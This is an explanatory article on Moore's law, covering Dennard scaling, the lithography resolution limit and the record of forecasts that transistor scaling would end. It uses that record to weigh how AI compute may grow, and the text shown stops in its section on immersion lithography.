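# Moore's law, its predicted end, and extreme ultraviolet lithography: the record and its use in forecasting AI compute

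## What Moore's law measures and how chips are printed

An integrated circuit, or chip, is a piece of silicon that carries transistors (electrically controlled switches) and the wiring that connects them. Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on the most economical chip doubles at a regular interval. Gordon Moore, an American chemist who later co-founded the chipmaker Intel, put the interval at one year in 1965 and at two years in 1975. The law describes the industry's progress and is not a law of physics. Chipmakers came to plan around it, which helped keep it true.

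Much of the doubling has come from smaller transistors, and how small a transistor can be depends heavily on lithography, which prints a circuit pattern on silicon by shining light from a patterned mask onto a light-sensitive coating. The most advanced kind, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, uses light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (nm, billionths of a metre) and entered volume production around 2019. EUV machines now print every leading AI chip. Anyone projecting how much calculation, or compute, AI developers will have in ten years therefore needs to estimate how long transistors will keep shrinking and what improvements that will bring.

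### The cost curve of 1965

Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, argued that the cost per component is lowest at a certain number of components per chip, which he put at about 50 at the time. Every chip needs a piece of silicon and a package, so in simple circuits the cost per component falls almost in inverse proportion to the number of components. But adding components also creates more ways to fail, which lowers the yield, the share of chips that work. Past some point, the scrapped chips cost more than the extra components save.

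Putting more transistors on a chip lowered the yield less than many engineers then assumed. In the early years, only 10 to 20 percent of individual transistors worked, so a chip with eight of them would almost never work if failures were independent. The lithographer Chris Mack explains in *The Multiple Lives of Moore's Law* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015) that failures were not independent because defects take up space. A single defect tends to ruin neighbouring transistors together, so the risk for two transistors side by side is about the same as for one.

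The Chip Letter's *Moore on Moore* traces the shape of the cost curve to two ingredients, the yield and what a component would cost if every chip worked. In symbols, if a chip costs C to make and a fraction Y(N) of chips with N components work, each working component costs

C / (N × Y(N)).

Suppose, as a simplification, that yield falls exponentially: Y = e^(−N/N₀), where N₀ grows as the process gets cleaner. The cost per component is then lowest at N = N₀, where it equals e × C/N₀. As N₀ rises, the minimum moves to larger circuits and a lower cost per component. Moore's law originally described this moving minimum, not the largest chip anyone could build or the average one.

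Moore saw that the number of components per chip that gave the lowest cost per component was roughly doubling each year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 in 1970, when each component would cost a tenth as much as in 1965, and 65,000 in 1975. (With twenty times the components at a tenth of the cost each, the best-value chip in 1970 would cost twice as much as in 1965.) He had little evidence for the trend. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, he drew his line through five points from 1959 to 1964. In *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, Moore (1995) recalled that he had not expected much precision and had mostly wanted to get across that the technology had a future.

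The 1965 forecast did not require smaller transistors. Moore estimated that manufacturers' existing tolerances allowed components to sit two thousandths of an inch apart. That spacing gives 250,000 components per square inch, so 65,000 would fit in about a quarter of a square inch. The forecast did depend on better yields, which he thought would take engineering effort but no new science.

### Where the doublings came from

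Moore (1975), in *Progress In Digital Integrated Electronics*, took the record apart to see what had driven it. His starting point was the first planar transistor of 1959, a single component built into the flat surface of the silicon. By 1975 annual doubling implied a rise of about 65,000-fold, or sixteen doublings, and he split it among three causes. (A die is the piece of silicon that becomes one chip.)

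| Source of growth, 1959–1975 | Factor | Doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Larger dies | about 20 | 4.3 |
| Finer lines and spaces | about 32 | 5.0 |
| Circuit and device "cleverness" | about 100 | 6.7 |
| All three together | about 65,000 | 16 |

"Cleverness" meant eliminating silicon area that components didn't use, such as the strips that isolated one from the next. It had contributed more than either larger dies or finer lines, and it was about to run out. The densest device on Moore's chart was a charge-coupled memory, whose active regions lie side by side with almost no wasted space between them, and he allowed for at most another factor of four. Without cleverness, 9.3 doublings remain for the sixteen years, or one every 1.7 years. Moore wrote that the new slope might be about a doubling every two years by the end of the decade.

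According to The Chip Letter, Moore credited the 18-month figure often quoted as Moore's law to his Intel colleague Dave House. House combined a two-year doubling of complexity with faster transistors to forecast that computer performance would double every 18 months.

### Four claims under one name

By 1995 Moore could remark that his name had become attached to nearly anything in the semiconductor business that plots as a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Four of these trends matter for forecasting:

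- the number of components on a chip, which in modern chips means transistors;
- transistor density, the number of transistors per square millimetre;
- the cost of one transistor;
- computing speed, meaning how fast a chip gets through a given piece of work.

The number of components per chip equals density times die area, and cost per transistor equals the cost per square millimetre of finished silicon divided by density. Each trend therefore depends on a factor that the others don't include.

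Component counts can keep doubling every two years even when density grows more slowly. In the microprocessor data behind *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* (2019), density doubled only about every three years until the mid-1990s, but dies grew enough that the count still doubled every two. Density can also grow faster than component counts. Mack noted in IEEE Spectrum that by 2015 factories could economically put more than 10 billion transistors on a logic chip, but only a few products came near that because most designs had no use for so many. For most designs, higher density instead made the chip smaller and cheaper.

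Higher density makes transistors cheaper only if the cost of each square centimetre of finished silicon does not rise fast enough to cancel the gain. For decades chipmakers held that cost roughly constant through better yields, larger wafers (the silicon discs from which they cut chips) and faster machines, so every gain in density made transistors cheaper. Over the decade to 2015, according to figures in IEEE Spectrum, the cost per unit of area rose about 10 percent a year while the area of a transistor shrank about 25 percent a year. Multiplying 1.10 by 0.75 gives 0.825, so a transistor still got about 17 percent cheaper each year. If the cost per unit of area had risen by more than a third a year, transistors would have become more expensive despite the same growth in density.

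Speed has diverged most visibly from transistor density. In the late 1990s clock frequency, the number of cycles a processor completes each second, rose 1.8-fold every two years. By the late 2000s it had stopped rising, while density continued to nearly double every two years. Designers used the extra transistors to build more complex processors instead, but performance rose more slowly than the number of transistors. Under a rule of thumb from Fred Pollack of Intel, which *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* cites, performance grows with the square root of the area, so doubling the transistors increases speed by about 40 percent. Placing several processor cores on one chip improves performance more, but only for work that can be split into parallel parts.

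In September 2022, Jensen Huang, head of the chip designer Nvidia, said Moore's law was dead, while Pat Gelsinger, then head of Intel, said it was alive and well. The Chip Letter suggests that such disagreements may come from loose definitions. A forecast that uses "Moore's law" without naming a quantity has the same problem.

### Dennard scaling

Chips once became faster as they became denser because shrinking a transistor in the right proportions also makes it switch faster. In *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974) showed how to shrink the MOSFET, the type of transistor in nearly all modern chips, in which the voltage on an electrode called the gate switches a current on and off. Their method divides all dimensions and voltages by a factor κ and multiplies the concentration of deliberately added impurities in the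 silicon by κ. This keeps the electric field inside the device constant and reduces current, capacitance and switching delay by a factor of κ. Power per circuit, which is voltage times current, and area both fall by a factor of κ², so power per unit of area does not change, and a chip of the same size can hold many more transistors without being harder to cool. The team tested the rule on transistors with κ = 5 and found that the electrical curves of the small device closely matched those of the large one once they rescaled voltage and current by five.

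For digital circuits engineers usually write the power spent on switching as

P = α × C × V² × f,

where α is the fraction of clock cycles in which a circuit switches, C the capacitance it has to charge, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. The typical κ for one generation, according to the National Academies, has been 1.4. Capacitance then falls by 1.4, V² falls by about 2, and the clock can run 1.4 times faster, so each circuit uses half the power in half the area. Now repeat the step with the voltage fixed. The fall in C and the rise in f cancel, each circuit uses as much power as before in half the area, and the heat per square millimetre doubles. Chipmakers have faced something close to this second case since the mid-2000s, when leaking current stopped them from lowering voltages much further.

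Dennard and colleagues warned of this in their 1974 paper, noting that shrinking a transistor does not make it turn off more sharply and that shrinking a wire does not improve its response time.

### Why node names measure nothing

A process node is a generation of manufacturing technology, such as N5 or 18A. In the 1980s the industry named nodes after the memory chips of each generation. By the early 1990s it named them after the size of the features that were shrinking, typically the length of the transistor's gate. Naming nodes by feature size worked as long as everything on the chip shrank together.

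It stopped doing so. Density depends mainly on pitch, the distance from one line to the next in a repeating pattern, and in the late 1990s gate lengths shrank to 0.54 of their former size every two years while pitches shrank to 0.62. Later, density also rose through changes that required no finer printing. Designers turned the transistor's channel on its edge (the finFET) and stacked electrical contacts on top of gates instead of beside them. *Retrospective on VLSI value scaling and lithography* estimates that such changes had nearly tripled density by 2019, beyond the gains from smaller pitches. Meanwhile, the number in each generation's name kept falling to about 0.7 times the previous one, as from 10 to 7 to 5. Shrinking every dimension of a transistor by that ratio would halve its area.

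The Chip Letter reports that the industry's own roadmap gave "5 nm" chips a spacing of 48 nm between gates and 36 nm between the finest metal wires. The best logic chips had passed 100 million transistors per square millimetre by 2019. At that density, each transistor has 10,000 square nanometres to itself, a square 100 nm on a side. Because names like "5 nm" are labels rather than measurements, the fact that 1 nm is only about five silicon atoms wide does not show that shrinking must stop.

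### Printing one layer

Other tools can draw finer patterns than light can. Scanning probes have placed single atoms. They write their features one after another, however, and Giannopoulos, Mochi and colleagues (2024), in *Extreme ultraviolet lithography reaches 5 nm resolution*, give this as the reason why they remain impractical for mass production. Photolithography prints a whole pattern at once. ASML's *Lithography principles*, from the Dutch maker of lithography machines, likens the system to a projector. One layer takes these steps:

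1. A coating machine spreads liquid resist, the light-sensitive material, over the wafer by spinning it, then bakes the film to drive off solvent.
2. The lithography machine, or scanner, locates the pattern already on the wafer and lines it up with the mask, a plate that carries the design for the new layer.
3. Light passes through the mask (in EUV machines it reflects off it), and the optics shrink the image and focus it on the resist. This exposure covers one small field, after which the wafer moves and the scanner prints the next copy.
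4. The light has changed how easily the resist dissolves. In the most common type the exposed parts become soluble, and a developer solution washes them away.
5. Etching, usually with an electrically charged gas, eats into the material wherever the resist has gone. The remaining resist shields the rest, and the factory then strips it off.

A complex chip may go through this cycle as many as 50 times, and every layer must line up with the ones below it. Engineers call the accuracy of this alignment overlay. It limits density, just as the fineness of the lines does, because designers must leave room for the worst misalignment. The metal regions on Fairchild Semiconductor's first planar transistor were five thousandths of an inch apart to allow for an alignment tolerance of half that. Moore recalled that the company could not build the device until a couple of years after the idea arose, because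 it could not at first align four masks in succession. He added that overlay has to improve as fast as resolution for chipmakers to get the full benefit of finer lines.

### The resolution limit

How fine a pattern a single exposure can print follows from a short formula:

half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA.

The half-pitch is half the distance from one line to the next, which is the width of a line when lines and gaps are equal. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect. It equals the sine of the cone's half-angle times the refractive index of the medium between the lens and the wafer. A sine cannot exceed 1, so neither can the NA in air. Water, with an index of about 1.45, raises this limit, and Mack (2004), in *Got a Litho Question?*, expected a practical maximum of 1.3 to 1.35. The factor k₁ accounts for everything else, including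 the direction of the illumination and the design of the mask.

k₁ has a floor, and the reason lies in how an image forms. A mask of parallel lines with pitch p splits light into separate beams, and the finer the pitch, the further apart they spread: the sines of neighbouring beams' angles differ by λ/p. The lens must catch at least two beams, because their interference produces the bright and dark stripes on the resist. If light strikes the mask head-on, the central beam passes through the middle of the lens, and its neighbours just make it through the edge when λ/p = NA. That gives a half-pitch of 0.5 λ/NA, the result derived in *Depth of Focus*, an extract from a lithography field guide. Tilting the light does better. The central beam can then enter at one edge of the lens and a neighbour at the opposite edge, so that λ/p can reach twice the NA. This halves the smallest pitch and, as SemiWiki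 explains, is where the usual limit of k₁ = 0.25 comes from. No single exposure can go below it.

The best of the older machines use deep ultraviolet light of 193 nm and have an NA of 1.35. At k₁ = 0.25 the half-pitch would be 36 nm. Mack considered a k₁ of about 0.28 attainable in practice, which gives 0.28 × 193 / 1.35 = 40 nm. This applies only to lines running in one direction, with two spots of light at opposite edges of the lens. A layout with both horizontal and vertical lines needs four spots. Mack put the practical k₁ for that case at about 0.39, which increases the half-pitch to 56 nm.

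Chipmakers can therefore print finer lines by raising the NA, lowering k₁ or shortening the wavelength, and Giannopoulos and colleagues report that the industry used these methods in roughly that order. The wavelength came last because changing it requires, as ASML points out, new light sources, optics and resists. Raising the NA reduces the depth of focus, the range of heights over which the image stays sharp. Depth of focus scales roughly as λ/NA², so a lens with a 10 percent higher NA prints lines about 9 percent finer but loses about 17 percent of its depth of focus.

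The formula limits pitch but not the width of a single line, which overexposure or etching can trim well below the half-pitch. This is how gates became narrower than the spacing of the pattern around them. A "5 nm" chip has a metal pitch of 36 nm, or a half-pitch of 18 nm. That is less than half the smallest half-pitch that one exposure with 193 nm light can print in practice, so a chipmaker has to build the layer from several exposures or extra processing steps, or use light with a shorter wavelength.

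## Forecasts of the end of scaling and how they turned out

Since the early 1970s, engineers have predicted when, or at what size, transistors would stop shrinking, based on the resolution of light, transistor physics, heat, cost and the size of atoms. Nearly all the forecasts based on light were wrong, but the warnings about heat came true. Some forecasts of continued progress were also badly wrong.

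### Optical resolution

Henderson's *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994) traced confident predictions of the end of optical lithography back to 1977 and reconstructed the calculation behind them. Experts at the time used the resolution formula, k₁ × λ / NA, with k₁ at about 1.0. They doubted that chipmakers could use wavelengths much below 240 nm and thought the NA could not exceed about 0.167. These values give a smallest feature of 240 / 0.167 ≈ 1,440 nm, or 1.44 micrometres (µm). Hardin's *Lasers in lithography* gives a similar figure, 1.25 µm, for the smallest feature that scientists of the 1970s thought light could print.

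The cap on NA came from the depth of focus, which chipmakers wanted to be three times the size of the smallest feature. With k₁ = 1, the feature size is λ/NA and the depth of focus is about 0.5 × λ/NA². The depth of focus is therefore about 0.5/NA times the feature size, which falls to three times at an NA of 0.167. The wavelength cancels out, so a better light source could not raise the cap. The leading machines also used mirrors to form their images, and engineers found it very hard to build mirror systems with a larger NA.

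All three inputs reflected the practice of the time and later changed. Chipmakers learned to work with a depth of focus no larger than the feature itself, which raised the cap on NA to 0.5. The Japanese companies Nikon and Canon made a series of breakthroughs in lens design. Better resists and process control brought k₁ down to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories. By 1994 experts had revised their estimate of the limit to about 0.2 µm, which optical lithography would reach in another three or four years at the industry's pace.

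The best machines using 193 nm light eventually printed a half-pitch of about 40 nm in one exposure, 36 times finer than the limit of 1977. The larger NA (1.35 instead of 0.167) accounts for a factor of 8.1, and the lower k₁ (0.28 instead of 1.0) for a factor of 3.6. The shorter wavelength accounts for a factor of only 1.24, although the experts had considered it the only practical way forward.

According to siliconindia's *The triumph of modern lithography*, the industry of the 1980s feared a "sub-micron barrier" and planned to switch to X-rays. The forecasts were expensive, as IBM alone invested more than a billion dollars in X-ray lithography, by Henderson's account. X-ray machines needed very costly light sources and fragile masks as small as the final pattern, but SemiWiki attributes the failure mainly to the assumption that light could not print below 0.25 µm. Developers of the first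 X-ray machines had aimed at 1 to 1.5 µm, but by 1994 they had to reach 0.1 µm to compete.

Moore told lithographers in 1995 that he saw no way for conventional optics to go beyond 0.18 µm. He admitted that "some of us said this about the one micron level", but he thought materials were the problem this time, because almost everything absorbs light at the wavelengths needed for finer lines. Optical lithography went beyond 0.18 µm, as it had gone beyond one micron. But Moore had ruled out only "conventional" optics, and he told the lithographers that they would have to come up with something new. How wrong he was depends on whether immersion lithography, which puts water between the lens and the wafer, counts as conventional.

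Optics & Photonics News' *Looking Back* (2021) reprints a 1991 estimate that ultraviolet machines would reach 0.3 µm, "perhaps slightly below". They soon did much better. *A Roadmap for Optical Lithography*, also in Optics & Photonics News, quotes an expert who said in early 2002 that the industry would need a replacement such as EUV for the 45 nm node unless some invention significantly changed optical lithography. Chipmakers reached that node with optical lithography, but because the forecast allowed for an invention, it is hard to establish that it was wrong.

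Engineers who underestimated the old technology also tended to be too optimistic about its replacement. According to Hogan, the conventional wisdom in late 2002 was that EUV machines would be in use by the end of the decade. They entered volume production about ten years after that date.

### The physics of the transistor

Hoeneisen and Mead (1972), in *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, concluded that the number of devices per unit of area would have to level off, and that at the current rate of growth chips would reach the limit within a decade. They worked out how small a MOS transistor (the type to which Dennard's rule applies) could become. Current in such a transistor flows from a source to a drain through a channel, and a thin layer of oxide separates the channel from the gate above it. The argument has four steps:

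1. The source and the drain are each surrounded by a zone without mobile charge. If the channel is so short that the two zones meet, current flows whatever the gate does.
2. Adding more impurities to the silicon makes the zones thinner, so the channel can be shorter.
3. With more impurities, the gate needs a stronger electric field to switch the transistor on, and too strong a field destroys the oxide.
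4. The oxide itself cannot be much thinner than 5 nm, because electrons then tunnel through it.

Together these constraints gave a shortest channel of about 0.15 µm, a tenth of the smallest in use, and a limit of 10 to 100 million transistors per square centimetre. Chips had about a thousandth of the maximum number of transistors, so reaching it would take ten doublings, or ten years at the rate at the time of one doubling a year.

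Density kept rising, and the best logic chips of 2019 had more than 10 billion transistors per square centimetre, at least 100 times the upper figure. Hoeneisen and Mead had stressed that their limits applied only to flat silicon transistors with a silicon dioxide insulator, "as we know them today", and chipmakers have since changed both the shape and the insulator. Even the narrower claim was somewhat too pessimistic, since by 1998 Intel was building flat transistors with silicon dioxide insulators and 0.1 µm gates.

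In 1998 the Intel engineers Thompson, Packan and Bohr wrote in *MOS Scaling* that conventional transistors would reach their limits in the 0.13 µm processes due in production in 2002. Their argument was again based on tunnelling. For about 25 years Intel had thinned the oxide in proportion to the channel length, keeping the channel roughly 45 times as long as the oxide was thick. They calculated that at an oxide thickness of about 1.6 nm, as much current would tunnel through the gate as leaked through a transistor that was switched off. They took that thickness as the limit, which put the shortest useful gate at 0.10 µm.

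In 1972 the same effect, tunnelling, had led to a limit of 5 nm, but engineers had since learned to accept more of it. Both figures depend on physics and on a judgment about how much leakage a chip can tolerate.

Thompson and colleagues also named the remedy, an insulator with a higher dielectric constant. A thicker layer of this material controls the channel as well as a thinner layer of oxide does, and fewer electrons tunnel through it. None of the candidates was ready. Most still needed a buffer layer of oxide, which would cancel much of the benefit, and a metal gate that did not suit the circuits of the day. Intel solved these problems and began selling chips with a hafnium-based insulator in 2007. By the mid-2010s, according to SemiWiki, the gates in phone chips were about 34 nm long, a third of the supposed minimum.

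### Heat

Hoeneisen and Mead also calculated how much heat densely packed transistors would give off. They found that heat would limit the number of transistors in static circuits that draw current even when idle. In complementary circuits, which nearly all modern processors use, heat would instead limit the switching frequency, and the transistors and wiring would run out of space before heat prevented closer packing. Three decades later, clock speeds levelled off while density kept rising.

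Leakage ended Dennard scaling by keeping chipmakers from lowering voltages much further. A lower supply voltage slows a transistor unless its threshold, the voltage at which it switches on, falls as well. But a transistor with a lower threshold leaks more when it is off. In Byte's *The Limits of Computing* (1998), the chip designer Steve Furber said that leakage increases tenfold for every 60 millivolts the threshold drops. At that rate, lowering the threshold by 0.3 volts would multiply leakage by 100,000.

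Engineers foresaw the heat problem. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* (2014) describes a 1999 talk in which Fred Pollack of Intel charted the power density of successive processors alongside that of a hot plate, a nuclear reactor, a rocket nozzle and the surface of the sun. Yet in April 2002 Pat Gelsinger, then Intel's chief technology officer, forecast processors with 10 billion transistors running at 30 GHz by 2010. The forecast clock speed was in line with the trend. The fastest processors of 2002 already ran at more than 2 GHz, and at the late-1990s growth rate of 1.8-fold every two years, clock speeds would have risen about tenfold in eight years.

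Intel released a 3.8 GHz processor in November 2004, and ten years later no standard commercial processor had reached twice that speed. Gelsinger's forecast for transistor counts was much more accurate, as factories could economically put 10 billion transistors on a chip by 2015. Clock speeds and transistor counts had risen together for years, and he extended both trends, but only the rise in clock speeds depended on lower voltages.

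The *Byte* article predicted that progress would level off during the following decade, at features just below 0.1 µm, a clock speed of 1 GHz and a supply of about 1 volt. In 2011 its author compared this with actual features of 0.035 µm and clocks of 1.5 GHz and called the forecast close to a bullseye. That is generous for feature size, because lines nearly three times finer allow about eight times the density, and shrinking had not levelled off. His figure for clock speed was also too low, since chips had reached 3.8 GHz in 2004, but he was right that clock speed would stop rising and that voltage would stop falling.

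*Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (Zhang, 2022) attributes about half of the earlier doubling of performance in each generation to higher frequency and the other half to the use of more transistors. After 2005 the gains from frequency were gone. HPCwire reports that Tom Conte, a former president of the IEEE Computer Society, told an interviewer that the industry had kept getting more transistors since then, "but they're really not all that much better".

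### Moore's own slowdown

Another forecast that came true was Moore's 1975 prediction that doubling would slow to about every two years once designers ran out of wasted space. He expected the faster growth to continue for five more years before the slowdown.

Moore later explained that he had known too much. Intel had a charge-coupled memory with more than 128,000 components almost ready and was developing a larger one. These memories would have kept the industry on the old curve. Then engineers discovered that alpha particles from packaging materials could erase bits in memory chips. Charge-coupled devices were especially sensitive, and Intel never sold the new memories. The slope changed immediately, as Moore's calculation had implied when he left out this inside knowledge.

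Growth after the slowdown was also faster than Moore had predicted. Semiconductor Digest puts it at about 60 percent a year, or a doubling every 18 months. At that rate, components per chip would have grown about tenfold in the five years to 1980. Moore had expected annual doubling to last until then, which would have meant 32-fold growth, so his forecast for 1980 was about three times too high. His forecast of two-year doubling after 1980 understated growth, and at these rates the two errors would have cancelled out around 1990.

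### Money

In 1995, Moore worried most about cost. A piece of production equipment had cost about $12,000 when he co-founded Intel in 1968, and he expected a lithography tool to cost $12 million within a couple of years. Wafers had grown to 16 times the area, but machines processed no more of them per hour. Sales growth could not cover rising costs forever, because the industry's sales had been about 0.1 percent of world output in 1986 and, if the trend continued, would reach 1 percent by about 2005, 10 percent by about 2025 and 100 percent by the middle of the century. Moore concluded that finance would increasingly control the rate of progress, but he gave no date for the end of scaling.

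Chip industry economist G. Dan Hutcheson argued in *Scientific American* in 1996 that billion-dollar factories did not mean an economic barrier was near. In a later retrospective for Chip History, *When the death of Moore's Law was greatly exaggerated*, he notes that factories now cost ten times as much and that there is still no such barrier.

Factory costs have risen more slowly than people in the 1990s expected. *Byte* put the doubling time at about three years. At that rate, the $1.3 billion that Intel was spending on an Arizona factory in 1996 would have grown to roughly $1 trillion for a factory opening in 2025. McKenzie (2023) gives $33 billion for a factory that TSMC, the Taiwanese contract chipmaker, planned to open in 2025. The factories differ in size, but the two costs imply a doubling about every six years. Forecasters who extended the cost curve made the same kind of mistake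 as those who extended the clock-speed curve.

Forecasts of chip yields were also too pessimistic. A chart from around 2004 showed yields falling with each generation, according to Semiconductor Engineering, but five generations later the 28 nm process yielded well. The extrapolation was based on processes continuing to add layers at the old rate, and it did not account for the fall in defects per layer.

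Rising costs reduced the number of companies that could keep developing new generations of chips. McKenzie counts only IBM, Intel, Samsung and TSMC as still able to develop the next one. This decline doesn't show whether each transistor kept getting cheaper.

The most official forecast of an end was also based on cost. The 2015 edition of the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors*, a joint projection by the world's chip industry, forecast that making transistors smaller would no longer be economical by 2021, according to MIT Technology Review's *Chip Makers Admit Transistors Are About to Stop Shrinking* (2016). Two years earlier, the roadmap had still projected shorter gates after 2020, according to Semiconductor Digest. The industry expected density to keep rising. Physics Today's *Transistors may stop shrinking in five years* (2016) mentions that manufacturers would probably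 raise it by layering transistors vertically.

This forecast was partly right. McKenzie puts the distance from one gate to the next in "2 nm" chips at closer to 50 nm, about the same as the roadmap's 48 nm for "5 nm" chips. These rough figures suggest that this dimension has hardly shrunk. Density still rose, from just over 100 million transistors per square millimetre in 2019 to 333 million in a "2 nm" chip from IBM, and chipmakers did not have to stack transistors on top of one another to get there.

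Roadmaps have been both too pessimistic and too optimistic. An edition from 2000 implied that memory would fill 94 percent of a chip's area by 2014, but designers found many more uses for logic. In the same period, chipmakers tended to start producing new nodes earlier than the roadmap had scheduled. Later the roadmap became too optimistic. According to HPCwire, the 2015 edition expected transistors with the gate wrapped all the way around the channel in about 2019, but TSMC did not adopt them until its "2 nm" generation.

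### Atoms

In August 2013 Robert Colwell, who had managed processor design at Intel and then directed a microelectronics office at the US defence research agency DARPA, said 2020 was the earliest date by which Moore's law could be called dead. Merritt (2013), in *Moore's Law Dead by 2022, Expert Says*, reports that Colwell would also have accepted 2022 and expected the end to come at 7 nm or 5 nm. Merritt cites stalled lithography and approaching atomic limits as reasons such predictions were becoming more common.

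Chipmakers went past both nodes. But Merritt defined Moore's law as doubling the number of transistors in the same area every two years, and Colwell's forecast held up well by that definition, since Zhang put the doubling time of density at more than three years in 2022. Density had grown about as slowly until the mid-1990s, when few people thought the law was dying, so the slowdown was hardly a collapse.

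Moore expected the size of atoms to stop progress eventually. In a 2015 interview that McKenzie quotes, he said he had never been able to see more than the next couple of generations, after which there always seemed to be a wall, "but those walls keep receding". He considered the speed of light and the size of atoms to be limits that would not recede, and thought the industry would be right up against them within a couple of generations.

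### What the failed forecasts prove

| Limit | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 1977, industry experts: no features below about 1.44 µm | Wrong; about 0.04 µm in one exposure |
| Light | 1994, industry experts: no features below about 0.2 µm | Wrong by a factor of five |
| Light | 1995, Moore: no path for conventional optics past 0.18 µm | Wrong, unless later optics were unconventional |
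| Light | 2002, unnamed expert: replacement needed at 45 nm without an invention | Optical lithography crossed 45 nm |
| Transistor | 1972, Hoeneisen and Mead: density levels off within about a decade | Wrong |
| Transistor | 1998, Thompson and colleagues: conventional transistors reach their limit in 2002 | New insulators allowed shorter gates |
| Wasted space | 1975, Moore: doubling slows after five years | Right, but it slowed at once |
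| Heat | 1998, Byte: clocks level off near 1 GHz within a decade | Right about levelling off, too low on speed |
| Heat | 1999, Pollack: power density cannot keep rising | Right |
| None | 2002, Gelsinger: 30 GHz by 2010 | Wrong by a factor of about eight |
| Money | 2015, industry roadmap: transistors stop shrinking by 2021 | Gate spacing nearly flat, density still rising |
| Atoms | 2013, Colwell: Moore's law ends in 2020 to 2022 | Wrong about shrinking, right about two-year doubling |

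Zhang repeats a joke that the number of people who believe Moore's law is dead doubles every two years. Hutcheson puts his own record on Moore's law at 38 to 0. A reader might infer that the next warning will be wrong too.

The chance that the next warning will prove right, as estimated from this record, depends on what one counts. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to estimate a chance from a short record, gives (s + 1) / (n + 2) for the next trial after s successes in n. If 38 warnings have failed, the next has a 1 in 40 chance of being right. But the rule assumes independent trials, and the forecasts about light came close to repeating a single mistake, putting overly cautious inputs into the same formula each time. If one counts kinds of limit instead, the warnings were right in two cases out of four, because heat and the exhaustion of wasted space stopped the trends they threatened,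 while light and the gate oxide did not. The rule then gives 3/6, or 50 percent. Neither number is a serious estimate, and the gap between them is a reason to give the method little weight.

Selective memory also distorts the count of failed and correct forecasts. People retell the failed ones at conferences because they make good stories. When a limit does stop a trend, engineers change the design, and people drop that trend from the definition of Moore's law. Few people now describe the law as being about faster clocks, so forecasts that clock speeds would stop rising rarely count as correct forecasts of its end.

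Hutcheson compares the belief that scaling will hit a wall to a conspiracy theory, because nothing can disprove it to believers. The belief that Moore's law continues cannot be disproved either if any increase in density counts as survival. Whether Huang was right to declare the law dead in 2017 and again in 2022 depends on its definition. If the law means rising clock speeds, he was more than a decade late. If it means that density doubles every two years, Zhang's doubling time supports him. If it means only that density keeps growing, he was wrong.

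Zhang proposes a curve with no end date, on which growth steadily slows. The logarithm of density rises with t / ln t, where t is the number of years since 1943. This curve slows much less than he suggests, because its slope falls by only about 14 percent between 1975 and 2022. That would lengthen a doubling time of 2 years to 2.3, but he reports three years or more. A smooth curve through the whole period can hide a recent slowdown, and so can a list of failed warnings.

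Some warnings failed because people acted on them. Thompson and colleagues published their limit with a list of replacement materials, and the industry adopted a material of that kind. The roadmap marked in red the requirements that nobody yet knew how to meet. James Meindl, who studied the limits of transistors, called this the "red brick wall". He told SpaceNews that it was serious even five years ahead, but that the industry had always needed inventions nobody could predict. Such warnings assume that nobody finds a remedy. When one fails, it shows that someone did, but gives little reason to expect the next remedy to come without effort or expense. Forecasts can also help bring about what they predict. Henderson points out that belief in a technology's limits diverts investment to its rivals.

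Asking which numbers in a forecast engineers can change is a better test than the track record. The resolution formula was correct in 1977 and still is, but engineers could change k₁ and NA. The 60 millivolts behind the end of Dennard scaling come from the spread of electron energies at room temperature, and better manufacturing can't lower that figure for an ordinary transistor. The size of an atom is also fixed, but it can't yet be used to date the end of scaling, because gates 50 nm apart still have about 250 silicon atoms between them.

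## How older ultraviolet light was stretched beyond its expected limit

The resolution formula for a single exposure is half-pitch = k₁ × λ / NA, so engineers can print finer lines by lowering k₁, shortening the wavelength (λ), or raising the numerical aperture (NA). They did all three with deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. As k₁ neared its lower limit of 0.25, they began to build single layers from several rounds of patterning. By 2018 chipmakers were producing 7 nm chips with 193 nm light, a wavelength almost ten times the width of the finest wires on those chips.

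### Shorter wavelengths, and the one that failed

The wavelength λ depends on the light source. Chipmakers moved from mercury lamps to excimer lasers, in which an electrical discharge briefly binds a noble gas to a halogen, forming a molecule that gives off ultraviolet light as it breaks up. Krypton fluoride produces light of 248 nm and argon fluoride 193 nm. Laser Focus World's *Lasers light the way to ever-shrinking chips* put the finest lines from the 248 nm lasers at 130 nm and said that chipmakers needed the 193 nm lasers in their factories by 2003 to print lines of 90 nm. Lines of 90 nm are 1.44 times finer than lines of 130 nm, but the shorter wavelength accounts for a factor of only 1.28, so the rest had to come from NA and k₁.

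Chipmakers planned to move next to the fluorine laser, at 157 nm, for the 45 nm node in 2007. Its lenses needed calcium fluoride, which turned out to be birefringent, meaning that it bends light by different amounts depending on the light's polarisation. This blurs the image. The effect is a property of the material itself, although engineers had blamed stress in the crystal and expected stress-free crystals to cure it. *Intrinsic Birefringence in Crystalline Optical Materials*, by Burnett, Levine and Shirley, examined the effect for both 193 nm and 157 nm lenses.

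Intel dropped 157 nm lithography in May 2003. According to *Lens problems scupper 157nm* (2003), lens makers could correct the birefringence by combining crystals in two orientations, but lens-quality material took about three months to make, and development slipped by 6 to 12 months. Peter Silverman, who led development of Intel's lithography equipment, said that the masks and their protective films would also be late, and that each delay left fewer chip generations over which to recover the investment. The German lens-material maker Schott disputed his conclusion, and IBM and Texas Instruments still supported the technology.

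ASML later blamed the failure of 157 nm lithography on the laws of physics. Accounts from the time suggest instead that the technology was possible, but that a better alternative appeared before it was ready. *Status of 157-nm optical lithography* (2005) concluded that development had been too slow to prevent 193 nm immersion from overtaking it.

### Water under the lens

By the early 2000s the best lenses had an NA of 0.93, close to the limit of 1 in air. Immersion lithography exceeds that limit by putting purified water under the lens, where 193 nm light has a wavelength of about 134 nm. Water therefore offered a larger improvement than switching to 157 nm light, and chipmakers could keep their lasers, masks and resists.

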